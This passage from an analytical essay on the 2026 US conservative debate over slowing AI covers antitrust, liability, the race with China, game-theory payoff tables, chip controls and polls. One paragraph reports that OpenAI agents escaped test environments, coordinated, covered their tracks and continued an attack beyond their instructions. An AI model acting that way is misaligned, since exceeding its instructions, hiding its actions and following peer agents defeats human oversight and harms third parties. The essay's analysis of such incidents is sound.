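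- If a rule halves everyone's pace to 10 points a year, the gap is still 20 points, but the challenger now needs two years to cover it. The rule has doubled the leader's head start.
- If a rule halves the pace only at the frontier, the leader gains 10 points a year and the challenger still gains 20. After two years both score 120, and the leader has lost its advantage.

Conservatives who distrust Amodei and Altman have reason to oppose a uniform limit on the speed of AI development. They have much less reason to oppose a limit that applies only to the most capable models, because the leading companies would lose their position.

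Greed alone also does not easily explain the events of September. Coxon gave up a lucrative job, Hubinger and Williams made statements unlikely to help their employers' sales, and hundreds of employees whose pay probably depends on their companies' growth asked for that growth to slow. Even National Review's editors allowed that the companies' leaders might have agreed so suddenly because of troubling developments they had not revealed. A warning that benefits the person giving it can also be true, and should still be investigated.

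The entrenchment charge gives people drafting a law good reason to be wary of uniform speed limits, confidential standards and antitrust exemptions, but it has little bearing on how dangerous the next models will be.

### "Well then, stop already"

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered that if Amodei wants to slow down, he can slow his own company. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes Sacks telling Amodei to stop pretending that he needs permission, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or a system of regulatory approval. Sacks thinks product liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful, since a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous lawsuits. He also argues that customers avoid models that act without authorization. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face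 in July, he said, it was "simply good business" for companies to give up some raw power in exchange for reliability.

He has a point about reliability. A bank will not buy an AI agent that might break into another company's computers, so an AI company that wants the bank's business has a reason to go more slowly. Liability works less well as the possible damage grows. A company worth $500 billion that risks causing $5 trillion in damage can lose only a tenth of that amount, so it will take risks that it would refuse if it had to pay for all the damage. If AI caused human extinction, the worst outcome people fear, lawsuits would be impossible.

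A company that stops alone removes only the danger from its own models. Shakeel Hashim, writing in The Guardian, called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off slowing down together but each gains by carrying on while the others slow. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) uses this against Amodei, saying that his own argument explains why a slowdown is nearly impossible. That is true if each company decides alone. To slow down together, companies in this position usually need an enforceable agreement or a law, and Sacks objects to both.

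The advice to slow down voluntarily also conflicts with the other reason Republicans gave for doing nothing. Johnson said that a moratorium would lose the race with China, but also that the companies could slow down without Congress. If all the leading American companies did so, China would gain just as much ground as if Congress had ordered it. The Free Beacon's editors take similarly conflicting positions. They agree with Sacks that Amodei should stop the coding if he is worried, but end by hoping that the technology elite will "shut up and code".

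The editors compare Amodei to Robert Oppenheimer, a comparison they take from John Podhoretz of Commentary magazine. Oppenheimer told President Harry Truman in October 1945 that he had blood on his hands and wanted atomic energy under international control, and Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist". The comparison insults Amodei but is a weak precedent, because Truman did not leave the bomb to private companies and product liability. In 1946 his government proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, and he signed a law that gave a new federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material.

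### Superintelligence as an imaginary monster

Sacks also called Coxon's warning a "well-orchestrated media op" designed to frighten the public into accepting a government takeover of AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Adviser Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*. Jordan Schachtel made a fuller case against the warnings in Dossier's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, which first appeared in American Greatness and was excerpted for Hot Air by Welborn (2026). Schachtel follows Trump's renaming and writes "SI" for all AI, so his term "SI models" does not mean superintelligent ones.

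He does not doubt that the warnings are sincere, but he objects that the people who give them treat increasingly capable software as if it were waking up. He says the models "escaped" because engineers had set up the test environments badly and left a way onto the internet, and that "software does not have an independent desire for freedom". He thinks words such as "alignment" and "risk" carry a hidden assumption that a conscious machine may turn on humanity, and that people who accept the words end up accepting the policies that go with them. He prefers engineering remedies such as access controls, monitoring and human approval of important steps, and names Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia as companies that sell them.

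An AI system can do harm without being conscious or wanting freedom, however, if it pursues a task by means its makers did not intend. The open route onto the internet explains how OpenAI's agents got out in July, but not what they did next. The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026) repeats reports that more than 1,000 agents got online, assigned one another roles and tried to cover their tracks. One of them noted that attacking an outside system went beyond its instructions and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A better-secured test would have prevented that attack but would not have changed how the agents behave, and that behavior matters more as models get better at finding ways out.

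Czerniawski handles the same incidents more carefully. He also blames misconfigured tests but accepts Anthropic's later finding that its models had behaved recklessly and leaned toward justifying harmful actions in their reasoning. He wants developers to isolate their tests, restrict access and train models to respect limits even when other safeguards fail. He reasonably asks Coxon which decisions endangered people, what evidence establishes the danger and which safeguards would address it. These incidents do not prove that a future system will escape all control. Anyone who predicts this must also assume that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that the means of control will not keep up.

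Schachtel concedes that people must test and monitor powerful AI, and even restrict it at times "if engineers aren't confident about their controls". Hubinger and Williams, who work on those controls, are not confident about them. There is therefore a case for holding some models back by Schachtel's own standard, though he would leave the decision to the companies' engineers rather than a regulator.

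Other critics objected more to the proposed ban on superintelligence than to a slower pace of development. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), published two days before Amodei's essay, favors regulation and better security over a ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would ban traits its sponsors say current AI already has. This objection is compatible with Schachtel's claim that superintelligence does not exist if the bill's definition is too broad, and a narrower definition would answer it.

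### Nicastro and Compact on what conservatives conserve

Luke Nicastro defended restraint in The American Conservative on 16 September without vouching for Amodei. He thought there were good reasons to question a company that was rushing toward a stock market listing, especially about technical matters that ordinary people cannot check. But he called it "sheer recklessness" to dismiss the warnings out of hand in 2026. He argued that conservatives have their own reason to listen, because they want to keep their values, institutions and way of life, and few things threaten to change these as quickly as AI. He noted that the builders themselves say they understand and control the technology less every day.

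The essay is mainly a warning about party politics. The White House had settled on beating China as its reason for developing AI quickly, and was experimenting with casting effective altruists, whose movement Nicastro described as a Bay Area version of utilitarianism, as a domestic enemy. He expected that, if this continued, a Republican Party wholly in favor of AI would face a skeptical Democratic Party by 2028, and rational discussion would then be over. He thought conservatives were still debating AI honestly among themselves and that the next year and a half would be decisive.

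Nicastro asks his readers for humility, which could lead a senator to vote either way on Hawley's testing program. The senator might support it because he does not know what the next model can do, or oppose it because he does not know what the program will become. But the essay shows that a conservative can judge a slowdown without first settling Amodei's motives. If the danger is the speed of change, a slower pace is desirable even if its proponent expects to profit.

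Compact took the argument from conservative temperament further in "On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative". The essay defines conservatism as preferring the devil you know, and argues that anyone who approves of a society's leap in the dark is "not a conservative". It describes AI as the ultimate unknown devil and Bernie Sanders, a socialist, as almost the only politician trying to hold it off. It cites his tolerance of gun ownership and skepticism of mass immigration a decade ago as earlier signs of his conservative side. It places him in an older left that wanted to give workers a larger share of the pie and to protect their independence and way of life.

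By this definition, Trump's AI policy is not conservative, and many people on the right would agree. But the definition covers only the leap itself and ignores the means of preventing it. Sanders wants to stop one leap by creating a federal department with power over an entire industry, which Buckley would also have called a leap. Sanders's bill therefore meets only half of the test if a conservative is someone who resists every kind of sudden upheaval.

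### Littlejohn's "Society Is Not Software"

In early December, days after Amodei repeated his call for a law to slow the AI race, Brad Littlejohn published "Society Is Not Software" in the online magazine Persona. Littlejohn now works for the conservative think tank American Compass. He begins with a senior government adviser who told him that the conservative way to regulate AI was to let the technology spread at its own pace and pass laws against specific problems, such as chatbots that coach people toward suicide, as they appeared.

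Littlejohn realized that the adviser, who came from the technology industry, thought of society as software, with harms as bugs to patch. AI companies take a similar approach, which they call "iterative deployment". They release a model, see what goes wrong and use the lessons in the next one. Littlejohn thinks this is a sensible way to improve an ordinary app, because customers can say what they dislike and an update can fix it, but a bad way to treat a society. The companies call themselves labs, but he says the real laboratory is "all of society, and especially our children".

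His objection holds for harms that a later patch cannot undo, such as a child's suicide or the years in which a student did not learn to write. Laws are also slow. If it takes three years to notice a harm, prove it and pass a law, and companies release a new generation of models every six months, the law will take effect six generations after the model that prompted it.

The adviser has a better case than Littlejohn allows. A legislature that acts before it has seen any harm must guess what the harm will be, and often guesses wrong. If lawmakers had acted on the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019, they would have written rules about spam and fake news, which would have done nothing about chatbots that befriend lonely teenagers. Oakeshott, too, preferred a remedy for a specific defect to a general scheme. But he also wanted changes to be small and slow enough for people to see the results before going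 further. A trial in a few schools would satisfy him. Releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people at once is a poor experiment because it leaves no one unexposed for comparison. Even software companies often test an update on a few users first.

Littlejohn therefore argues that Burke's humility supports his own side. The adviser thought nobody should regulate AI yet because nobody can predict its effects, but Littlejohn thinks this uncertainty obliges the innovator to show what society stands to gain and account for what it stands to lose. He offers the companies a dilemma. If AI is a new intelligent species, introducing it needs far more justification than the open immigration policies that have convulsed Western democracies. If it only imitates a person, as he is convinced it does, its designers must justify asking people to play along with a pretense. He also reminds conservatives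 that the left has habitually told them they were on the wrong side of history about marriage and sex. He finds it strange that so many of them now embrace "permissionless innovation", the principle that inventors need not ask anyone before releasing something new. That comparison will persuade only people who already regret the sexual revolution, but the dilemma does not depend on it.

Yet he does not think conservatives can simply yell "Stop". He writes that competition between companies and countries almost guarantees that anyone who tries will be "pancaked on the tracks". Instead, he draws on Polanyi's point about the rate of change to argue that even if AI is coming anyway, that does not mean it should come as quickly as possible, because laws, customs and institutions need time to adjust. He also thinks people have some choice of direction, and he would refuse efficiency gains that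 come from treating human beings as commodities.

If competition makes a halt impossible, it should also make a slowdown very hard. Littlejohn can answer this objection by separating development from deployment, both of which he wants slowed. A country that slows the development of its best models may fall behind its rivals. It gives up much less by keeping companion chatbots away from children or requiring a human to decide medical claims, and it needs no treaty to do either. Littlejohn wants to slow down mainly because he is uncertain how society will respond, even more than how the models will behave, and most of society meets AI through deployment. His argument therefore best supports restraint in deployment, where competition matters least. It gives less support to people who fear that a superintelligence will escape during testing, before anyone has deployed it.

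### Who is the innovator?

Littlejohn and Czerniawski both put the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about who that is. For Littlejohn it is the AI companies, and for Czerniawski it is Amodei, who he says should have to persuade customers, investors and other developers "on the merits" rather than use governments to make his preferred pace compulsory.

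Hooker's rule does not decide between them, because it protects what is already in force, and that includes both laws and customs. American law lets anyone build and sell an AI model, so whoever wants to forbid it is proposing something new. But people also have settled ways of working, teaching, courting and praying, so a company that upsets them is proposing something new too. Hooker wanted to protect both laws and customs, and he did not have to choose because the Puritans were attacking both.

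Stopping AI would require a lot of state power, as the Sanders–Casar bill shows with its federal department, approval scheme and prison terms. The Blaze thought the bill might turn out to be "a classic case of bloated leftism". Oakeshott warned that the total change is always larger than the intended one, which applies to government departments as much as to machines. Officials who can refuse to approve a model because it is dangerous may later refuse one because they dislike its output. Czerniawski fears that an international agreement would bring in foreign restrictions on speech, since Britain and the European Union already regulate online content in the name of safety.

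The invented example used earlier to show what waiting is worth can include this danger. Take the case in which the change had a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 200. Now suppose that both waiting and refusing need a new authority to enforce them, and that this authority has a 5% chance of lasting abuse that would cost 100. That takes 5 from each of the two:

| Choice | Without the cost of a new authority | With it |
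|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | −11 | −11 |
| Wait for the signal | 1.2 | −3.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −5 |

Every choice is now bad, and waiting is the least bad. Adopting at once becomes the best choice only if the chance of abuse exceeds about 12%. If the harm from the new technology is repairable, with a loss of only 10, adopting at once is worth 8, and waiting, which was worth 5 before, is worth nothing. So the fear of state power is a strong objection to a licensing system for ordinary chatbots and a weaker one to a system for models that might do irreversible damage on a vast scale. A person who thinks tyranny is as hard to undo as an AI catastrophe will assign a larger loss to abuse. With a loss of 200, a 6% or 7% chance of abuse is enough to make adopting at once the best choice.

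Congress can also write an end date into a law, as Hawley and Blumenthal did in their testing bill, while nobody can set one for a model once people have downloaded copies of it. Government agencies tend to outlive their purposes, but an end date makes officials justify renewing the law every few years.

The critics also compare government control with a free market that no longer exists. Officials held back finished models over the summer of 2026 without a published standard. In the week of the "hoax" posts, Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, called for the government to nationalize AI in order to control it, and Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar". If officials will have power over AI companies anyway, a law that defines when they may use it could leave them with less discretion than they have now.

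Partial nationalization, the form of state power Bannon prefers, would give the public some control over the men he distrusts, but it would also give the Treasury a share of their companies' profits. A government that depends on that money has a reason to let the companies grow, just as a state that taxes casinos has a reason to keep them open. Populists who want AI slowed would do better to have the government inspect the companies than own part of them.

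Fear of a cartel and fear of the state lead to different remedies. If the companies agree among themselves to slow down, under an antitrust waiver, no large new agency is needed, but the biggest firms gain the most influence over their rivals. A regulator independent of the companies could prevent that, but it would make the government stronger. A conservative who takes both fears seriously has most reason to support laws that cover only the most capable models, set public standards and expire unless Congress renews them. For the chatbots now in homes and schools, he can turn to state legislatures and school boards, which already have the power to act.

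## Competition with China and whether a halt could hold

Even a carefully written American law would not stop Chinese companies from developing AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave this as his reason for rejecting a moratorium in September 2026. According to WKAR, he told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," and called losing the race "a threat to every single American."

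President Trump agrees and is more confident. He called advocates of a slowdown "treasonists", the Hindustan Times reported. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for AI.

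Others on the right describe the race as a struggle for survival. Senator Rick Scott of Florida told a conference of lawmakers and technology executives that China's government wants to destroy the American way of life, Fortune (2026) reported. Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* likens people who want restraint to the hippies who thought America could get along with the Soviets by destroying its own nuclear weapons.

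The objection assumes that China would keep going, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain lasting power over the other, and that this is a greater danger than superintelligence itself. It is strongest against an open-ended halt by America alone. If Trump is right about the lead and it is 12 months, China would catch up a year after America stopped, assuming China kept its present speed. If America only halved its pace, the lead would last two years.

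The risk of losing to China is a weak objection to safety tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing a new model for dangerous abilities costs about $25 million, and that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1% to the cost. Tests also take time, especially if a company has to wait for an official's approval, but a few weeks matter little to a country that is a year ahead.

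### Three conservative replies

Geoffrey Miller, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says there is nothing to win by racing China to build it. "We're racing off a cliff," he told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025. He thought Xi Jinping might agree to stop if he understood that the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up all its power to an "ASI-emperor". This argument relies on Xi's desire to stay in power, not on his kindness or trustworthiness. Miller said that two players who both see the danger can easily agree to stop, and that neither would be tempted to break the agreement, because secretly building a superintelligence would be suicide.

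Steve Bannon wants to force China to slow down. His proposed quarantine would cut China off from American chips, technology and laboratories while Washington imposed tougher rules on American companies. This answers Johnson, since a China without advanced chips could not easily overtake a restrained America. But sending Chinese researchers home would give Chinese laboratories more skilled people.

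Brad Littlejohn does not expect anyone to stop the race, but he thinks people can still choose how fast it goes. He wrote in a 2023 WORLD column that people who can't put the genie back in the bottle should at least settle on their three wishes before letting him out. In *An America First agenda for AI?*, he asks for "a subordination of market imperatives to national interests". A government could use that principle to restrain a company or to order it to race, so that principle alone does not answer Johnson. Littlejohn's reply works best for products used at home and in schools, where restraint gives China no advantage.

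### A game for two countries

A constructed game shows where these people part company. The numbers are invented. The United States and China each choose whether to stop or to race toward superintelligence, and *p* is the chance that people can control the first one. If they can't control it, everyone gets 0. If they can, the country that built it alone gets 4 and the other gets 1, while two countries that raced get 2 each on average. If both stop, each keeps 3. Before anyone knows whether control will work, the choices are therefore worth:

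| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | 3 each | America *p*, China 4*p* |
| **America races** | America 4*p*, China *p* | 2*p* each |

If China stops, America gets 3 by stopping and 4*p* by racing, so it does better by racing only when *p* is above 0.75. If China races, America gets *p* by stopping and 2*p* by racing, so it does better by racing whenever *p* is above 0. China faces the same choice.

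When *p* is above 0.75, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both end up with less than the 3 they would get by stopping together. An agreement would need strict enforcement, because each side would gain by cheating. When *p* is between 0 and 0.75, "both stop" and "both race" are each stable, because neither country wants to cheat on a halt the other is keeping and neither wants to stop alone. The dispute is then about trust and whether each side can check what the other is doing.

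How much America must trust China depends on *p*. If America thinks there is a chance *q* that China will really stop, stopping is the better choice when *q* is greater than *p* / (3 × (1 − *p*)).

| Chance of control (*p*) | Racing alone | Both racing | Confidence in the other side needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 each | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 each | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 each | 33% |
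| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 each | 78% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 each | no amount is enough |

Trump calls the danger a hoax, which puts *p* close to 1, and at that value he is right to race. Johnson has given no estimate and does not need one, because he assumes China will race, and in that case racing is the better choice at any *p* above 0. Anyone trying to change Johnson's mind has to address China's behavior, since more evidence that AI is dangerous would not persuade him unless it also changed what China does.

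Miller's estimate of the extinction risk puts his *p* well below 0.5, and he is right that neither side would then be tempted to cheat on a ban the other was keeping. But his claim that the agreement would be easy follows only if *p* is almost 0. If *p* is 0.3, a government that is 90% sure its rival is racing should race too.

Bannon says he is no doomer, yet he has called AI a bottomless pit, which suggests a *p* in the middle. His quarantine is meant to remove the right-hand column of the first table, where China races, so that America can stop and keep its payoff of 3. Littlejohn's argument about homes and schools does not depend on *p*.

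The game treats losing control as no worse than getting nothing. If *p* is just under 0.9, as Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk would suggest, the best choice for both countries in the game is to race. Few people would accept that risk for a prize only a third larger than what they already have. If losing control has a payoff of −20 for everyone instead of 0, racing against a rival that has stopped is the better choice only when *p* is above about 0.96.

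The two governments may also disagree about *p*. If Trump believes it is 0.9 and Xi believes it is 0.3, America will race, and China's best response is to race too. One confident government is enough to start a race, so Miller would have to persuade both.

Racing may make control less likely, because hurried engineers skip precautions. Suppose a country racing alone has a 0.6 chance of keeping control, but the chance falls to 0.25 when both race. Joining the race is then worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and staying out is worth 0.6. Whenever a second racer would cut the chance of control by more than half, a country does better to stay out even if its rival keeps racing, so Johnson's objection fails in that case.

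### Could self-interest support a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyze a fuller version of this game. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, both face a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, they face none. A safe win has a payoff of 1. They vary how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead one state is, how uncertain the path to superintelligence is, and how bad losing control would be compared with a safe win.

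The results depend mostly on how bad losing control would be. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology:

- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint pause is stable, but so is a joint race.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state does better to pause even if the other races.

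If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. They also fall if the loser keeps some of the benefits.

The constructed game treats the two countries as equal, but the paper also describes a case in which a state with a large lead may choose to pause while the one behind it races. Suppose, for example, that the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does better to pause, because it would still win about 62% of the time, and safely, while the other state tries to catch up. In this case Johnson's prediction about China is correct, but stopping is still the right choice for America. In this model, a long lead lets America pause and still probably win, whereas Trump treats such a lead as a reason not to brake.

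That result also shows a weakness in the paper. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in their mathematics a state that pauses can still win. This is closer to slow and perfectly careful development than to the ban Miller wants, which leaves no winner. They also assume that a pause removes all the danger.

The 15% figure is an assumption based partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The authors note that median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%. They list other simplifications, including that there are only two states, and that each chooses only once, knows how bad a catastrophe would be, and behaves as one rational person without elections. They expect that more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium.

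Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for a ban on superintelligence. The paper concludes that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because experts, voters and governments have grown more worried since 2023. Its examples of government concern, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the founding of public AI safety institutes, mostly predate Trump's return to office. Trump would have to sign an agreement, and his "hoax" posts are evidence that he does not share this concern.

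### The option to stop later

Many conservatives would rather wait, and stop AI only if the danger becomes clear. Peter Barnett of MIRI, a research institute that favors a halt, asks in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments could still stop it by then.

He starts from a treaty under which states would forbid training any model with more than a set amount of computing. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips as they leave the factory, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

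The treaty concentrates on training because training is much easier to detect than the use of a finished model. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a single small cluster can then run it. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it like any other file, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

Even the limit on training weakens with time, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of this reduction range from 3 times to 60 times a year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At the faster rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years, and inspectors would have little chance of finding so few.

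Barnett sorts 15 developments that would make restraint harder by whether governments could undo them:

| Can governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can run without people |
| Difficult | Chips that nobody has tracked; a spread of chip factories; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; a more divided world |
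| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett's paper corrects the earlier example of the value of waiting, which assumed that people who wait for a signal can still say no when it arrives. If they lose that ability in the meantime, waiting is worth much less. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so he recommends acting early. This is a burden-of-proof argument, and it has the usual difficulty that someone who can't say where a point of no return lies can always ask for more caution.

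The full treaty would also require extensive government oversight. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which few conservatives in Buckley's tradition would welcome. The steps he wants now are milder and would not stop anyone from building a model. They include tracking chips, keeping chip factories in a few places, funding research on chip monitoring, making companies report their models' abilities, and talking to China.

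Barnett argues that a state needs largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, because either way it has to know who is training what. This is a problem for people who want only a slower pace. It is greatest for Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development, since a government could slow the spread of products without that monitoring.

When discussing inspections, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Ronald Reagan's administration began the talks and George H. W. Bush signed the first treaty, so conservatives have a precedent of their own. Erwin's comparison with the Cold War applies to unilateral disarmament, which neither president carried out. But AI software is much easier to hide than missile silos, which inspectors could count.

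### Chip controls in December 2026

Both Bannon's quarantine and Barnett's treaty depend on controlling chips, and American policy has been inconsistent. Trump says America must beat China, but his administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to Chinese customers case by case. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records reported in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Some may not have arrived, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said, "We are arming China by selling these chips."

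Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required a license for certain shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

Congress wants to go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three measures to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measures are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

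- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism that tracks their location or keeps an inventory of them.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips.

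A House committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier version of the first measure in January, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, supports all three. The parties agree on restraining China much more easily than on restraining American companies.

Conservatives disagree about whether export controls on chips work. Scissors and Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (AEI, 2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while it protects loopholes for China. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns that controls teach China to manage without American chips. He voted in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

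Huawei's growth is evidence that Chinese suppliers can fill a gap, but China might well have wanted its own chips even if American ones had been freely available. The satellite example is more useful as a warning about effects over decades. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, controls that delay China for five years and then stop working may be good enough for a race, though not for a lasting ban.

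The Chip Security Act might also help enforce a halt, though few of its sponsors have called for one. Barnett wants governments to require location tracking on new AI chips so that they can one day enforce a halt, while Congress wants similar tracking to catch smugglers. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has now said it will require some foreign customers to use software that can locate its processors.

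### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing it. In September Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

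Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told reporters that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". During the same trip he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

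These steps would do little to sustain a halt because they include no training limits or inspections. An alert channel could still help, since a government that reports its own accidents gives its rival some evidence about how dangerous the technology is and how honest the reports are. In the constructed game, both affect whether a country should stop.

### What China has said about its intentions

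Beijing rejected the American call for a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, Chinese AI executives have generally not called for a slowdown, and the government treats AI as a source of growth and power. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

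Johnson can fairly cite all of this. But Beijing's response does not fit well with Trump's suggestion that critics of AI may be playing into China's hands. If Beijing simply wanted America to slow down, it could have praised Amodei. Its anger makes more sense given that the calls for a slowdown came with demands for tighter curbs on Chinese companies.

Chinese officials also say they see dangers. The minister of state security published an essay that September listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China's internet regulator has warned that developers need to watch for AI progress beyond human control. Xi said in Washington that AI should develop "for good" and remain "under human control" (Business Today, *Trump Xi meet*), and he repeated the second phrase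 in Shenzhen (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). A Global Times article argues that no "winner" of the race could escape AI's risks (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). That is close to Miller's cliff, but the article uses the point to argue for developing AI together.

Public statements are weak evidence of what a government will do, and Beijing gains from looking more responsible than Washington. The minister's fear for the regime is more believable, because the Communist Party guards its power closely, and Miller hoped to use that fear. China has warned about loss of control while continuing to build. A government that takes the danger seriously but expects its rival to race would do much the same, and so would one that wants to win and is only being polite. An offer to limit training under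 inspection would help show which kind of government China has, but Trump has already said that America will not slow down, so Beijing has little reason to respond to one.

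## Republican voters, the 2026 elections and the data center moratorium

President Trump rules out a slowdown, but about half of his party thinks AI is moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said that AI in the United States was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Among all adults, 8% said it was developing too slowly.

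People who think AI is developing too fast may not want the government to slow it, because they distrust Washington or fear China more than they fear AI. The share of Republicans who favor restraint therefore depends heavily on what else pollsters include in the question.

From 2021, Pew surveys found Republicans more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The parties have also switched places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that it would do so effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The most likely reason is that Trump had replaced Joe Biden, so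 these polls partly measure trust in whoever is president.

### When the question mentions China

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully, to manage the risks to the country, over developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose careful development, though Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to choose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

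The question let people choose caution without giving anything up. A survey that Politico published in May 2026 instead asked respondents to choose between making sure AI was safe, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first, according to Politico's *Poll*.

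An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that about six in ten Republicans are MAGA supporters. If the proportion is the same among Trump's voters, about 47% of his voters would accept faster Chinese progress for the sake of safety. That is a large minority to disagree with the president's main argument, but it is well below the support for caution that Fox News found.

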